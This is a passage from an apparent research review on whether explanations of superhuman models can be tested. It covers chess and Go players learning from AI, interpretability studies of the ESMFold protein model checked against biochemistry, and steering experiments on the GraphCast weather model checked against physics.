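Both kinds of text helped. On the simpler score, o3's text closed 56% of the gap between unaided play and the best possible result, and the book's text closed 45%. On the stricter score, o3's text closed 27% and the book's 33%. Cui and colleagues conclude that o3 described the main line well but may have prepared students less well for other replies. An explanation of a chess plan can therefore seem better than it is if researchers test only the moves they expect.

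This experiment does not meet the standard of transfer. The text stayed on the screen while the students solved the puzzle it described, and often told them which move to play. A student could follow these instructions without learning anything useful for the next position. The study by Shymanski and colleagues, despite its flaws, did test people on new puzzles after removing the explanations.

Cui and colleagues also ran a larger test in which language models tried to solve 100 other puzzles. A list of the concepts in each puzzle, such as a fork, did not help o3, which scored 0.611 with the list and 0.622 without it. A weaker model improved from 0.195 to 0.320 with the list. Both did much better when given Stockfish's lines, with o3 scoring 0.851 and the weaker model 0.602. Even a correct name for one of AlphaZero's concepts might therefore be of limited use to a player who doesn't know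 how to apply it.

Language models were also unreliable substitutes for human readers. On the stricter score, o3 benefited more from its own text than from the book's, while the students benefited slightly more from the book's. Similarly, language models in Ai and colleagues' work preferred explanations that did not help people.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale, because professionals have been studying with superhuman programs for years. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed about 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each move, they calculated

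gap = (win probability after the AI's move) − (win probability after the player's move)

If the AI's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.5 points.

Shin and colleagues compared how much Go players improved after each of two kinds of AI became available. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, players could see only the moves it made. From October 2017, open-source programs such as Leela Zero also let them enter any position and see each move's win probability and the predicted continuation. The researchers found a meaningful improvement only after the open-source programs arrived. They conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning, and that seeing its moves alone may not be enough.

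This conclusion goes a little too far. The open-source programs gave players more information about each move, but they also gave them unlimited examples and feedback on their own games. Players may also have needed a year or two to absorb AlphaGo's ideas. The program's search produces a win probability and a list of likely moves, but these don't explain why the network evaluates a position as it does. The grandmasters in the chess study received much the same kind of material.

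A longer study from 2023, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, by Shin, Kim and colleagues, used KataGo to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million professional Go moves. The moves came from the first 60 of each game, in games played from 1950 to 2021. Their quality changed little for 66 years but rose clearly after 2016 and 2017.

The researchers also looked at the move that first made each game differ from every earlier game in the database. Before superhuman AI, these novel moves were on average 0.61 percentage points of win probability worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09. Players also began to make novel moves earlier in the game.

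Go players may have memorised the programs' moves, so the researchers tested for this. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the rest showed a similar improvement when these were removed. Move quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, even though 99% of games have already reached a new sequence by move 21. It rose too for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves, where a memorised sequence would not help.

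These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences. They could still have memorised local patterns and used them in new positions, but doing so successfully would still mean learning something that transfers. A more serious limitation is that nobody assigned players to study with AI, so other changes around 2016 could have contributed. KataGo also resembles the programs that players learned from, and may overrate moves that suit its own style.

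Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured a change in style rather than quality. They calculated "strategic tension", which is how much the fates of different groups of stones and disputed areas depend on each other. Tension is low when players can treat each fight separately and high when a move in one place affects several others. They found a significant rise in tension (p = 0.002) across about 150 professional games from each four-year period between 1980 and 2026. Since 2016, the tension in professional games has come close to Leela Zero's level.

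However, the rise in tension began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues note that Go programs had recently improved by adopting Monte Carlo tree search but still could not beat top professionals. Tension then peaked between 2016 and 2019 and stayed high. This timing suggests that AI accelerated a change that had already started, perhaps for other reasons. Higher tension also does not mean better play. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners' messy local fights create a lot of it.

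The 2023 study is much better evidence that professionals improved. The 2026 study suggests that their games also came to resemble the programs' games, but neither study can show which ideas the players learned.

### Learning from a model that nobody has explained

Go professionals became better players with the help of networks whose algorithms are still unknown, which shows that people can learn from a model without anyone having explained it. The players learned about Go, just as the useful explanations in the experiment with forks and pins described the position on the board, not the engine.

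Professionals had also been studying with open-source programs for years before a program trained to attack KataGo first revealed KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups. If this study had given people a good understanding of how the programs judge whether stones are safe, someone might have noticed the weakness earlier.

The grandmaster study is more closely connected to the network, because Schut and colleagues used a direction in AlphaZero's activations to choose the puzzles. If the control experiment showed that players improve specifically on the concept they studied, that would show the direction picks out something coherent that people can learn. This would be an achievement for interpretability and much stronger evidence than a plausible label. The result still would not show that AlphaZero uses the direction when it chooses a move, or how the network computes the direction.

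A different test could distinguish people who understand the model from people who have only learned from it. In most of the study's puzzles, AlphaZero's move is presumably also the best one, so a player can match it either by understanding AlphaZero or by playing well. Puzzles that a network gets wrong can separate these two abilities. In the puzzles that Leela solves in an intermediate layer and then gets wrong, a good player should choose the winning sacrifice, while someone who understands Leela should predict that it will play a safer move. Researchers could ask people for both the best move and the network's move, before and after they study an explanation. Getting better at finding the best move would show that they had learned chess, while getting better at predicting the network's move would show that they had learned something about the network.

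Even this test would measure prediction, so people might pass by learning that Leela plays cautiously, without knowing how it weighs safety against attack. The test also works only for tasks that people can attempt themselves, which excludes predicting the shapes of proteins.

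## Checking explanations of protein models against biochemistry

Biochemists have spent decades measuring proteins and working out what holds them together, so we can judge explanations of ESMFold by another standard, agreement with independent science. The features that researchers find in the network, and the connections between those features, should fit what biochemists already know.

### From a sequence to a structure

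Biochemists call the amino acids in a protein its residues. Some stretches of the chain coil into helices, and others extend into strands. Two neighbouring strands that run in opposite directions, joined by a short loop, form a hairpin.

ESMFold starts with the language model ESM-2, which turns each residue into a list of 2,560 numbers. A second module, the folding trunk, then processes the protein in 48 blocks and keeps two sets of activations, the single representation and the pair representation. *Structure, Not Sequence* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first has 1,024 numbers for each residue and the second has 128 for each pair of residues. For a protein of 100 residues, that makes about 100,000 numbers in the first and 1.28 million in the second.

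The single representation starts from ESM-2's output and mostly describes individual residues, including their type and chemistry. The pair representation starts with only the residues' positions along the chain and ends up largely describing how far apart they are in space. Each block passes information between the two representations in both directions. A structure module then converts the result into coordinates, which ESMFold can feed back through the trunk for another round.

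### Matching the language model's features to a database

In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) studied the language model that feeds ESMFold. They compared the features of their SAEs with 476 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that experts annotate by hand. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.5:

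F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A feature with a precision of 90% and a recall of 30% scores only 0.45. The features matched 233 concepts (49%). They matched three quarters of the protein domains, which are large units that recur in many proteins, but only about a sixth of the short motifs. The scoring is lenient in one respect, because a feature that is active anywhere in a domain gets full credit for it.

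With 20,480 features and 476 concepts, there are nearly ten million possible matches, and some could arise by chance. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model that learned to fold proteins, therefore labels a feature only if it predicts the concept on new proteins better than an untrained dictionary does. By that rule, 13.7% of the features received labels, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary. But a missing annotation counts against a feature, so comparison with a database penalises the features most likely to be new, such as one that detects real binding sites nobody has recorded.

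Parsan and colleagues also checked how much of ESMFold's behaviour their features preserve. When they replaced ESM-2's output with a version rebuilt from the features, the average error in the predicted structures was 3.2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), compared with 3.1 for the unmodified model. Removing ESM-2's output raised the error to 15.1. They used only 17 proteins, after excluding any on which ESMFold had done badly.

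A steering experiment on ESMFold used myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. One feature tracked how strongly residues avoid water, and residues that avoid water usually end up inside a protein. Steering against this feature increased the predicted surface exposed to water by 31.5%, as biochemistry would suggest, even though ESMFold still received the correct sequence.

The control results were less consistent. Pushing the feature in the other direction should not have exposed more surface, but at the highest strength it exposed 16% more. In another comparison, the weakest push against the feature raised the exposed surface by 128%, while a push ten times as strong raised it by 113%. If the feature simply controlled how much the residues avoid water, we would expect the stronger push to have a larger effect. The study steered only one protein, and Parsan and colleagues acknowledge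 that simpler methods might produce the same result.

### One hairpin through the folding trunk

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, intervened in the trunk itself. They illustrate a hairpin with the sequence SWTWENGKWTWK, in which each letter stands for an amino acid. This is trpzip2, a small designed protein. According to *Folding Mechanism of Beta-Hairpin Trpzip2*, its measured structure turns at residues 6 and 7, so residue 5 faces residue 8, residue 4 faces residue 9, and so on. Residue 5 (E, glutamate) is negatively charged and residue 8 (K, lysine) is positively charged, and the attraction between such pairs helps stabilise many hairpins. Lu and colleagues report averages over thousands of cases, but this example illustrates what each intervention changes.

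The researchers first copied activations from a hairpin into a helical region of another protein, or the reverse. When they patched both the single and pair representations in all 48 blocks, the region took on the donor's shape in about 4,000 of 10,000 attempts. For those 4,000, they then patched one representation in one block at a time. Patching the single representation worked about 40% of the time at the first block and rarely after the eighth. For trpzip2, this patch replaces 12 lists of numbers, one per residue. Patching the pair representation, which replaces 12 × 12 = 144 lists for trpzip2, began to work around block 25 and peaked at about 22% near block 35.

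The hairpin must therefore depend on the single representation early on and on the pair representation later. Information moves from the single to the pair representation mostly in the first ten blocks, and in the other direction mostly in the late blocks. For the early transfer, which concerns residues i and j, the trunk computes a list u from one and a list v from the other, and uses them to update the pair representation:

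update = (uᵢ × vⱼ, uᵢ − vⱼ), entry by entry

Suppose one entry in each list recorded charge, as −1 for glutamate and +1 for lysine. The product would be −1 for residues 5 and 8, which attract, and +1 for residues 8 and 12, two lysines that repel, so the trunk could use the sign to distinguish attraction from repulsion. Lu and colleagues show only that a probe can read a residue's charge from the pair representation, not that the trunk uses such a product. But when they disabled this update in the early blocks, patching the single representation almost never produced a hairpin.

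To test charge directly, they computed a charge direction by subtracting the average activations of negative residues from those of positive ones. In helical proteins, steering one helix towards positive charge and its neighbour towards negative produced hairpins, mainly when they steered the early blocks. When they gave both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge, the strands moved about 10 ångströms apart. In a further test on very small proteins, the effects grew smoothly with steering strength above a threshold.

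This is considerably stronger evidence than the myoglobin experiment, but Lu and colleagues applied matching charges only to hairpins and opposite charges only to helices. Almost any damage to a hairpin would separate its strands, so a better test would apply both treatments to the same proteins.

In the late blocks, a linear probe on the pair representation predicted the distance between residues with an r² of about 0.9. Steering pairs of residues that face each other, such as 4 and 9, towards a distance of 5.5 ångströms also produced hairpins. However, this took a push of 20 standard deviations, compared with 3 for charge, which raises the earlier concern about unnatural activations. ESMFold's confidence scores for the altered structures were low, and a program that designs sequences for a given shape could not find any that would fold into them. The interventions show how the trunk's activations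 affect the predicted structure, but the resulting proteins may be physically impossible.

Trpzip2 also shows how an explanation can agree with textbooks and still be wrong. *Folding and Stabilization of Native-Sequence-Reversed Proteins* attributes trpzip2's exceptional stability to two pairs of tryptophans (W) that pack together across the strands. Charge steering shows that charge can make ESMFold produce a hairpin, but it doesn't show that ESMFold folds trpzip2 because of the charges at residues 5 and 8. Researchers could test this by separately disrupting the charge information at those two residues and the information about the tryptophans, then comparing how often the hairpin disappears.

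### A circuit and its biochemical score

Liu and colleagues trained SAEs on the trunk's single and pair representations at five depths and used a language model to label 8,567 features. They classed 91% of the pair features as geometric, compared with 57% of the single features.

The 91% excludes 350 of the 2,972 pair features because their categories, such as disulfide bonds, involve both sequence and geometry. Including them in the total would lower the share to about 80%. The labelling could also have favoured geometry, because the summary the language model received for each pair feature consisted mostly of geometric measurements, including the typical distance between the residues. When Liu and colleagues swapped the questions for the single and pair features, the pair features still came out as geometric. But they kept the summaries the same, so this control can't rule out that the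 summaries influenced the labels.

Their other tests don't rely on a language model's judgement in the same way. They scored probes for various properties by the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Adding the trunk's features to ESM-2's activations raised this score from 0.636 to 0.954 for predicting whether two residues are in contact, but left it at 0.827 for predicting whether a residue is buried. The trunk therefore adds information about relations between residues, which is what its designers built it to do.

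One of their controls shows how a high score can mislead. Cells attach sugars to certain asparagines, and the feature that seemed best at detecting these sites scored 0.950. It scored 0.563 when the sites were compared only with other asparagines, so it was mostly detecting asparagine.

Liu and colleagues then traced how features in one block affect features in a later one. They raised the upstream features gradually from zero to their real values and added up each one's effect along the way to get its credit. If a downstream feature were the product of two upstream features with activations of 2 and 3, each would get a credit of 3, for a total of 6. They used the large credits as the edges of a circuit. To check the edges, they ablated upstream features of the single representation, which changed the downstream features 1.42 times as much as a matched control did. The ablation had a larger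 effect than the control in only 62% of cases. For pair features, the figures were 1.64 times and 88%.

In the final step, a program checked the edges against biochemistry by applying keyword rules to the labels. For example, an edge from a leucine feature passes if the other label contains a word like "buried", "core" or "long-range". About 73% of some 1,760 edges passed.

Some of these rules are very easy to satisfy. Eight of the 20 amino acids count as having long-range contacts, including leucine, which is usually buried, and lysine, which is usually exposed. When an edge connects the two representations, a single feature in the "contact" category passes with every geometric class in the rules, so it can't fail. Liu and colleagues don't report how often randomly paired features would pass. A score of 73% would be impressive if that rate were 30%, but would mean little if it were 65%.

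### What an unsupported edge could mean

The remaining 480 or so edges may be more interesting, because a network that has learned something new about proteins should have some edges that don't match a list of known facts.

| Upstream feature | Downstream feature | Why the edge failed |
|---|---|---|
| Helix ends and tight turns | Long-range contact between exposed coils | A turn acts locally, but the contact spans the protein |
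| Contact between helix residues four places apart | Valine | Valine is less suited to helices |
| Glycine and histidine | Two cysteines joined by a disulfide bond | Neither residue provides a cysteine |

The method is probably wrong to reject the edge from turns to long-range contacts. The rules contain no relation between local features and long-range geometry, so they reject every such edge, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. But a turn changes the direction of the chain, so it can help bring distant parts together.

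The valine edge is harder to judge. The label may describe only part of what the feature detects, or ESMFold may have learned a misleading association. The edge could also be reasonable, since many helices contain valine.

The edge from glycine and histidine to disulfide bonds could be a small discovery. Cysteines and histidines often bind a zinc ion together, and cysteines bound to zinc are not available for disulfide bonds. A nearby histidine might therefore help ESMFold tell zinc-binding cysteines from those that form disulfide bonds. If so, the histidine should make the disulfide feature less active, which researchers could check inside the network. But this guess also comes from existing biochemistry, and an entirely new relation would be much harder to think of.

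When an explanation of a protein model disagrees with textbooks, the method may be faulty, the model may be mistaken, or the model may have discovered something. Comparison with textbooks can't distinguish these cases. Agreement can also hide mistakes, because a language model trained on the textbooks writes the labels, and rules based on the same knowledge then grade them. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) describes a general form of this problem, in which scientists sometimes need theories about a subject to interpret a model that is supposed to give them insight into that subject. A label that sounds like known biochemistry then partly reflects what the interpreter already believed.

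### Predictions made in advance

A successful laboratory prediction made in advance would be much better evidence than agreement with textbooks, provided that existing knowledge doesn't already imply the result. Suppose a result is 90% likely if an explanation is right. If the result is 80% likely on existing knowledge alone, which is similar to most cases of agreement with textbooks, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the explanation by only about 1.1. The odds would rise ninefold if existing knowledge made the result only 10% likely.

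Lu and colleagues suggest an experiment that could be adapted to check an explanation against biochemistry. Influenza hemagglutinin, a protein on the surface of the virus, changes shape in acid because some of its residues gain charge. ESMFold predicts only one shape for each sequence, but researchers could steer along the direction in its activations that represents charge to imitate the effect of acid. They could publish the steered prediction for a protein whose shape in acid nobody has measured, and then measure it.

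Even a correct prediction would mainly support a claim about the protein. To credit a particular feature, researchers would also have to show that ESMFold makes a different prediction without it. Liu and colleagues found that removing any single feature changed the predicted structures little, so researchers may have to test groups of features.

Researchers have used feature detectors to produce some candidates for laboratory work. They applied the detectors to 300 human proteins with no annotated functional sites and found possible sites in 231 of them. Of the 1,121 cysteines that the detectors flagged as part of a disulfide bond, 594 had a possible partner close enough to bond in the predicted structure. This check is a useful filter, but it relies on predicted structures rather than measured ones. Individual features also seemed to predict how mutations change a protein's stability, but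 the score fell to 0.55, barely above guessing, when no protein appeared in both the training and test data.

Other work on protein and genome models also offers hypotheses. *InterPLM* (2024) suggests that models may rely on patterns people have not found. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (2025) reports features that correspond to known causes of heat stability, and proposes that predictive features with no known function are involved in unknown mechanisms. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes an SAE for a genome model and says it could lead to a deeper understanding of biology. These hypotheses still need experiments to confirm them.

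Biohub (2026), a research organisation, reports laboratory successes in using its newer protein models to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* also describes about 16,000 interpretable features in one of the models. A working binder shows that the model can design binders, but it would support a feature's label only if that feature had determined which proteins to make. Lu and colleagues cite a closer example from outside protein and genome models, the discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning.

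### Agreement between separately trained models

Lu and colleagues repeated their experiments on OpenFold, a reimplementation of AlphaFold2, and Boltz-1, whose design follows AlphaFold 3. In both, patching the single representation worked early in the trunk and patching the pair representation worked late, although pair patches worked over most of the trunk in Boltz-1. Charge and distance steering produced hairpins in all three models.

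They then tested whether activations from one model would work in another. For each block, they rescaled the pair representations and found the rotation that best aligned the two models. A rotation preserves distances and angles, so it can't create a match between unrelated representations. The rotation accounted for about 90% of the variation between OpenFold and ESMFold, and 75% between Boltz-1 and ESMFold. The match disappeared when they shuffled the residue pairs. Patching the converted activations into ESMFold produced the donor protein's shape up to 15% of the time for OpenFold and 10% for Boltz-1, compared with 22% for ESMFold's own activations.

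This makes it unlikely that the two stages are specific to one network. The method also detected a real difference between the models, which is important for the kind of agreement that Schuster and Boge recommend. Boltz-1 transfers information from the single to the pair representation only in its first four blocks, and in the experiments the transfer also ended after those blocks.

But the three models don't provide independent evidence. They all refine a pair representation with similar operations and must turn it into coordinates, so it is not surprising that they all store distances there. The laboratory structures used to train them come mostly from a single public archive, the Protein Data Bank. ESMFold also learned from millions of AlphaFold predictions, so it may have inherited errors from the family of models it agrees with.

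The shared use of charge is more informative because none of these designs requires it. But all three models could have learned that opposite charges often face each other in natural proteins without learning anything about electrical forces. This is a serious possibility because Zhang and colleagues found that ESM-2 relies on evolutionary patterns. Models that agree in general can also differ in individual decisions, as the separately trained AlphaZero networks did in the Ruy Lopez.

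A model with a very different design would be a better test. Lu and colleagues mention SimpleFold, which predicts structures without a pair representation. If SimpleFold also moved from chemistry to geometry, shared architecture would be a less likely explanation. Newly designed proteins would help with the problem of shared data because they have no evolutionary history. Trpzip2 is a designed protein, but its structure is already in the Protein Data Bank.

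### Sullivan's argument about link uncertainty

Scientists may not need to understand ESMFold to learn about proteins from it. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2019) argues that the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon through a model is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the two, not the model's complexity or opacity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty. One of her examples is a network that predicts illnesses such as schizophrenia and severe diabetes more accurately than competing models. On her view, what doctors can learn from it depends mostly on evidence that the patterns it uses are connected with the illnesses.

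The two stages in the folding trunk illustrate this argument. Lu and colleagues note that earlier research on real hairpins also suggested stages, in which residues far apart in the sequence influence folding early and hydrogen bonds form later. But ESMFold learned to predict finished structures, which doesn't require its blocks to follow the order in which a protein folds. Even complete knowledge of the trunk would not settle whether the resemblance is a coincidence, though measurements of proteins as they fold could.

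Critics reply that this works only for a modest kind of understanding. An accurate model can show that a sequence leads to a shape, but explaining why requires knowing what the prediction depends on. Someone who knew only that ESMFold predicts trpzip2 correctly could not tell whether the charges or the tryptophans were responsible.

Opacity also makes it harder to gather the evidence Sullivan asks for. Comparing predicted and measured structures supports the link between ESMFold's output and real proteins, but researchers can't test whether a pattern inside the model corresponds to a cause of folding until they have found the pattern. Sullivan's position is consistent with this, since Sullivan's later work says that a model's inner details matter less than the higher-level features it relies on. That is a good reason to look for those features, but it doesn't require a complete account of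 the network.

The amount of evidence an explanation needs also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that higher stakes call for stronger external validation and more transparency. A laboratory that uses ESMFold to choose which of 50 proteins to test first can tolerate a wrong explanation, because it will discover bad choices through testing. It needs much better evidence if it relies on an explanation to decide which proteins it can safely leave untested.

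## Checking explanations of weather models against physics

Researchers can test an explanation of a weather model by disturbing the input or an internal feature and checking whether the forecast changes as physics predicts. This standard, lawful response, goes beyond checking that a feature's label agrees with textbook knowledge. For example, if a network represents a hurricane, strengthening that representation should lower the pressure at the storm's centre and speed up the winds by a matching amount.

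### What the known equations can check

Some physical laws give exact figures. The thickness of a layer of air between two pressures depends on its average temperature T, in kelvin:

thickness = (287 × T / 9.81) × ln(p₁ / p₂)

In hydrostatic balance, pressure supports the weight of the air above. Each degree of warming should make the layer between 1000 and 500 hectopascals, roughly the lowest 5.5 km of the atmosphere, about 20 metres thicker. Researchers can check this in any forecast, even if they don't know what the weather will be.

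But the equations relate temperatures, pressures and winds, not activations, so they can't directly test a claim about a network's internal steps. A forecast can also be very wrong while satisfying the equations it is checked against. *Evaluating Dynamical Fidelity through Predictive Structure in Physical Representations* (Lassen, Thomson and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a model can satisfy every law on an incomplete list and still be far from the true dynamics. For example, a network could keep wind and pressure in balance in every hurricane but move all the hurricanes too slowly.

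Lassen and colleagues therefore also tested how one process leads to another, using relationships they found in ERA5, the reanalysis used to train GraphCast. In the winter stratosphere, GraphCast and two other AI models each departed from these relationships in ways that ordinary forecast errors did not show.

### Finding a cyclone feature in GraphCast

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs on GraphCast's activations after layer 8 of 16. GraphCast covers the globe with a mesh of 40,962 points and has 512 activations at each. The main SAE represents the activations at each point with 32 of 4,096 features, so a researcher can plot any feature on a world map.

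They first looked for features that rise and fall daily or yearly. One followed the extent of Arctic sea ice, which is not in GraphCast's input. This is only a correlation, and anything that follows the northern winter will also roughly follow the ice. An SAE trained on a GraphCast with random weights also had daily and yearly features, so some of these cycles come directly from the data.

For cyclones, MacMillan and Ouellette used maps on which people had marked real storms. They trained a probe on each feature to predict whether a mesh point was inside a cyclone. The best, feature 3243, had an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single activation. Only about four points on the mesh are inside a cyclone at a typical time, so 0.48 is respectable. SAEs had less of an advantage for atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, because a single activation already scored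 0.30.

Feature 3243 is active over Hurricane Ida and follows it to land. But Ida is also visible in GraphCast's input, which includes wind and pressure. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that such a feature might only be detecting strong rotation. A probe on the raw input, like the one in the AlphaZero study, would show how much the network adds, but they don't report one. They compared the trained and random networks only by looking at the most active features, which in the random network mostly marked fixed regions of the globe.

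### Strengthening Hurricane Ida

MacMillan and Ouellette then altered feature 3243 during a ten-day GraphCast forecast that started on 28 August 2021, as Ida began to intensify rapidly. At every six-hour step, they multiplied the feature by a fixed number between 0.5 and 1.5. Higher numbers made the storm stronger but left its path roughly the same. At 1.5, the storm grew out of control and became physically unrealistic.

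They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed the balance of forces around a hurricane:

9.81 × slope = v² / r + f × v

Here v is the wind speed around the centre, r is the distance from it, and f reflects the Earth's rotation. The slope is how steeply a surface of equal pressure rises away from the centre. At Ida's latitude, a wind of 40 metres per second 100 km from the centre requires a rise of about 1.9 metres per kilometre. If steering increases the wind to 50 metres per second, the rise should increase to about 2.9 metres per kilometre. For moderate changes to the feature, wind and pressure stayed in balance.

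This response obeys physical law, but the feature may not be responsible for the balance. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the rest of the network might correct the effects of their intervention. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, give some reason to take this possibility seriously. They converted the activations after each layer of GraphCast and two other models into weather maps. Large-scale winds and pressures were in balance at every depth, while smaller scales came into balance only in the later layers. GraphCast's last eight layers and its decoder, which turns activations back into weather, could therefore produce a balanced storm from a fairly crude signal for a stronger cyclone at that location.

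### Comparing features with controls

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same SAE and added controls. They labelled each feature by the conditions in which it was unusually active, such as rising air, and say these labels are only statistical associations. They then altered two features, one associated with convection and one with low-level rotation, in forecasts of seven rapidly intensifying storms.

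Reducing the convection feature to its normal level for calm weather removed a median of 2.5 hPa of the storm's fall in pressure. Reducing the rotation feature removed 3.0 hPa, and reducing control features removed less than 0.1 hPa. Gu and Last chose controls that were active about as often as the convection feature across the globe, but inside the storms the controls had only about 2% of the activity of the group of convection features. Reducing a feature that is almost absent will have little effect, so the comparison shows that the effect is specific to features active in the storm, but not that it depends on what they represent. Random changes of equal size would be a better control. Gu and Last tried these for the convection group but give no figures for the result.

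GraphCast tends to forecast storms that are too weak, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features. At the best setting for each storm, amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by 2% to 75%, with a median of 51%, and amplifying the rotation feature reduced it by a median of 42%. A forecaster would not know the best setting beforehand, so the table shows the results when Gu and Last chose each storm's setting using only the other six storms.

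| Forecast | Median error in central pressure |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | about 6.5 hPa |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 hPa |
| Rotation feature amplified | 2.5 hPa |
| Average past error added to the forecast | 2.3 hPa |

The rotation feature did well, although correcting for GraphCast's average error did slightly better. Agreement with ERA5 is also an imperfect goal, because ERA5's central pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements.

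Amplifying either group of features also increased the activity of feature 3243 during Ida, by up to 65%. Since all of these features are in the same layer, the increase probably came through the forecast: a stronger storm at one step activated the cyclone feature more at the next. So feature 3243 responds to the strength of the storm and can also change it. Removing the feature completely would show how much GraphCast normally depends on it, but neither study did this.

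In another experiment, Gu and Last found a large effect from a feature with no weather label. It was active at the same mesh points even when they rotated all the weather around the globe. Setting it to zero increased the error in a standard measure of large-scale weather by 19% after two days, while removing a feature with similar coverage had almost no effect. They conclude that a feature can matter without having a physical meaning. That seems right, but a feature that hardly varies with the weather can't carry much information about it. Setting it to zero may mostly remove a constant that later layers depend on. Replacing the feature with its average would test this.

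### Whether the feature depends on the autoencoder

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs on each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They measured how well a feature's active area overlapped the storm (F1), how closely its strength followed the storm's intensity, and whether it was most active where pressure was lowest.

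In the main SAE for layer 8, feature 613 had a median F1 of 0.512, and its activity correlated at 0.644 with the pattern of low pressure. The next-best feature had an F1 of 0.203. For Hurricane Dorian, feature 613 was weak while the storm was forming, reached an F1 of 0.846 near its peak, and faded before the storm did. The feature may therefore represent mature, well-organised cyclones better than cyclones in general.

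The results from the other four SAEs were less clear-cut. The best F1 varied from 0.345 to 0.512, and in one SAE the leading feature was only 0.027 ahead of the next. Information about intensity was spread across hundreds of features. Whether GraphCast seems to have a single "cyclone feature" therefore depends partly on which SAE a researcher happens to train. Liu, Li and colleagues argue that the overall organisation is more reproducible than any one feature, and say their results don't show that GraphCast uses these features.

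In an ordinary SAE, a feature is zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Because weather often changes abruptly, Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, let each feature learn its own curve and applied this nonlinear SAE to a small weather model called SONNY. The nonlinear SAE had 975 of its 1,024 features in use, compared with 566 for an ordinary SAE, though the counts are not quite comparable because Cheon used a different test for whether a nonlinear feature was in use. The nonlinear SAE reproduced slightly less of the variation in the activations (84.2% against 86.6%), but its features overlapped less.

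For the European heatwave of June 2019, the nonlinear SAE had a feature centred within 2 degrees of the event, while the ordinary SAE's best match was 51 degrees away. But both had a feature within 3 degrees of Typhoon Mangkhut. A cyclone is apparently distinctive enough for the ordinary SAE to find, so the typhoon comparison doesn't support Cheon's claim that nonlinear features are essential.

Cheon writes in the abstract that steering confirmed the typhoon feature, but reports steering only for the heatwave feature. Adding that feature warmed the forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 °C on average, and the warming increased almost linearly with the amount added. Cheon interprets this as a continuous scale of heatwave intensity. However, small changes near the end of a network often have proportional effects, and the experiment had no control direction for comparison.

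### Disturbing the weather instead of the network

Another way to test lawful response is to change the weather that a model receives. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, did this with Pangu-Weather, an AI model that also learned from ERA5. They started from the average weather for a season, x̄, which is smoother than any real day. Pangu-Weather would normally turn this into something else, so they subtracted that change at every step:

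next state = N(x) − (N(x̄) − x̄) + f

N is the network and f is any steady disturbance, such as heating. If x equals x̄ and f is zero, the atmosphere does not change, so any change after a disturbance must be a response to it. The effects of a local disturbance spread outwards gradually, as they should. Hakim and Masanam had expected them to reach the whole globe immediately, because nothing in training prevented that.

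In one of their four experiments, they lowered a pressure surface by 100 metres in one area and left the air at rest. Physics predicts that the air will start moving towards the low, and that the Earth's rotation will then turn it until it flows around the low. After one hour, the forecast had winds of about 5 metres per second towards the low. After three hours the winds had strengthened and turned clockwise, and after six they blew almost parallel to the lines of equal height.

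In another, they placed weak low-pressure systems over the tropical Atlantic. Those weaker than about 5 hPa did not develop, while stronger ones became hurricanes. When they removed all moisture from the air, a system that had previously intensified died out quickly. Real hurricanes also need a strong enough initial disturbance and get their energy from moisture.

Hakim and Masanam conclude that the model has encoded realistic physics. Its agreement with theory is impressive for such artificial conditions, but they say it holds "qualitatively, if not quantitatively", and they did not run the same experiments in a physics-based model. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) makes that kind of comparison by taking the disturbances that most affect cyclones in the AI model FuXi and putting them into a physics-based model.

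GraphCast did poorly in a different test. Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, ran four AI models for 60 days. From day 30, they replaced the temperatures with the true ones every six hours and checked whether the model corrected its other variables. They also did this with winds. Overall, the variables they had not replaced improved by 20.5% for GraphCast and by between 42.6% and 52.2% for the others. When they inserted temperatures at all 37 of GraphCast's levels, the forecast became unstable, so they had to leave out the top 11. GraphCast may have learned less about how temperature and wind are related, or it may handle a mixture of real and predicted weather badly because such a mixture was not in its training data.

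### Small errors that grow too slowly

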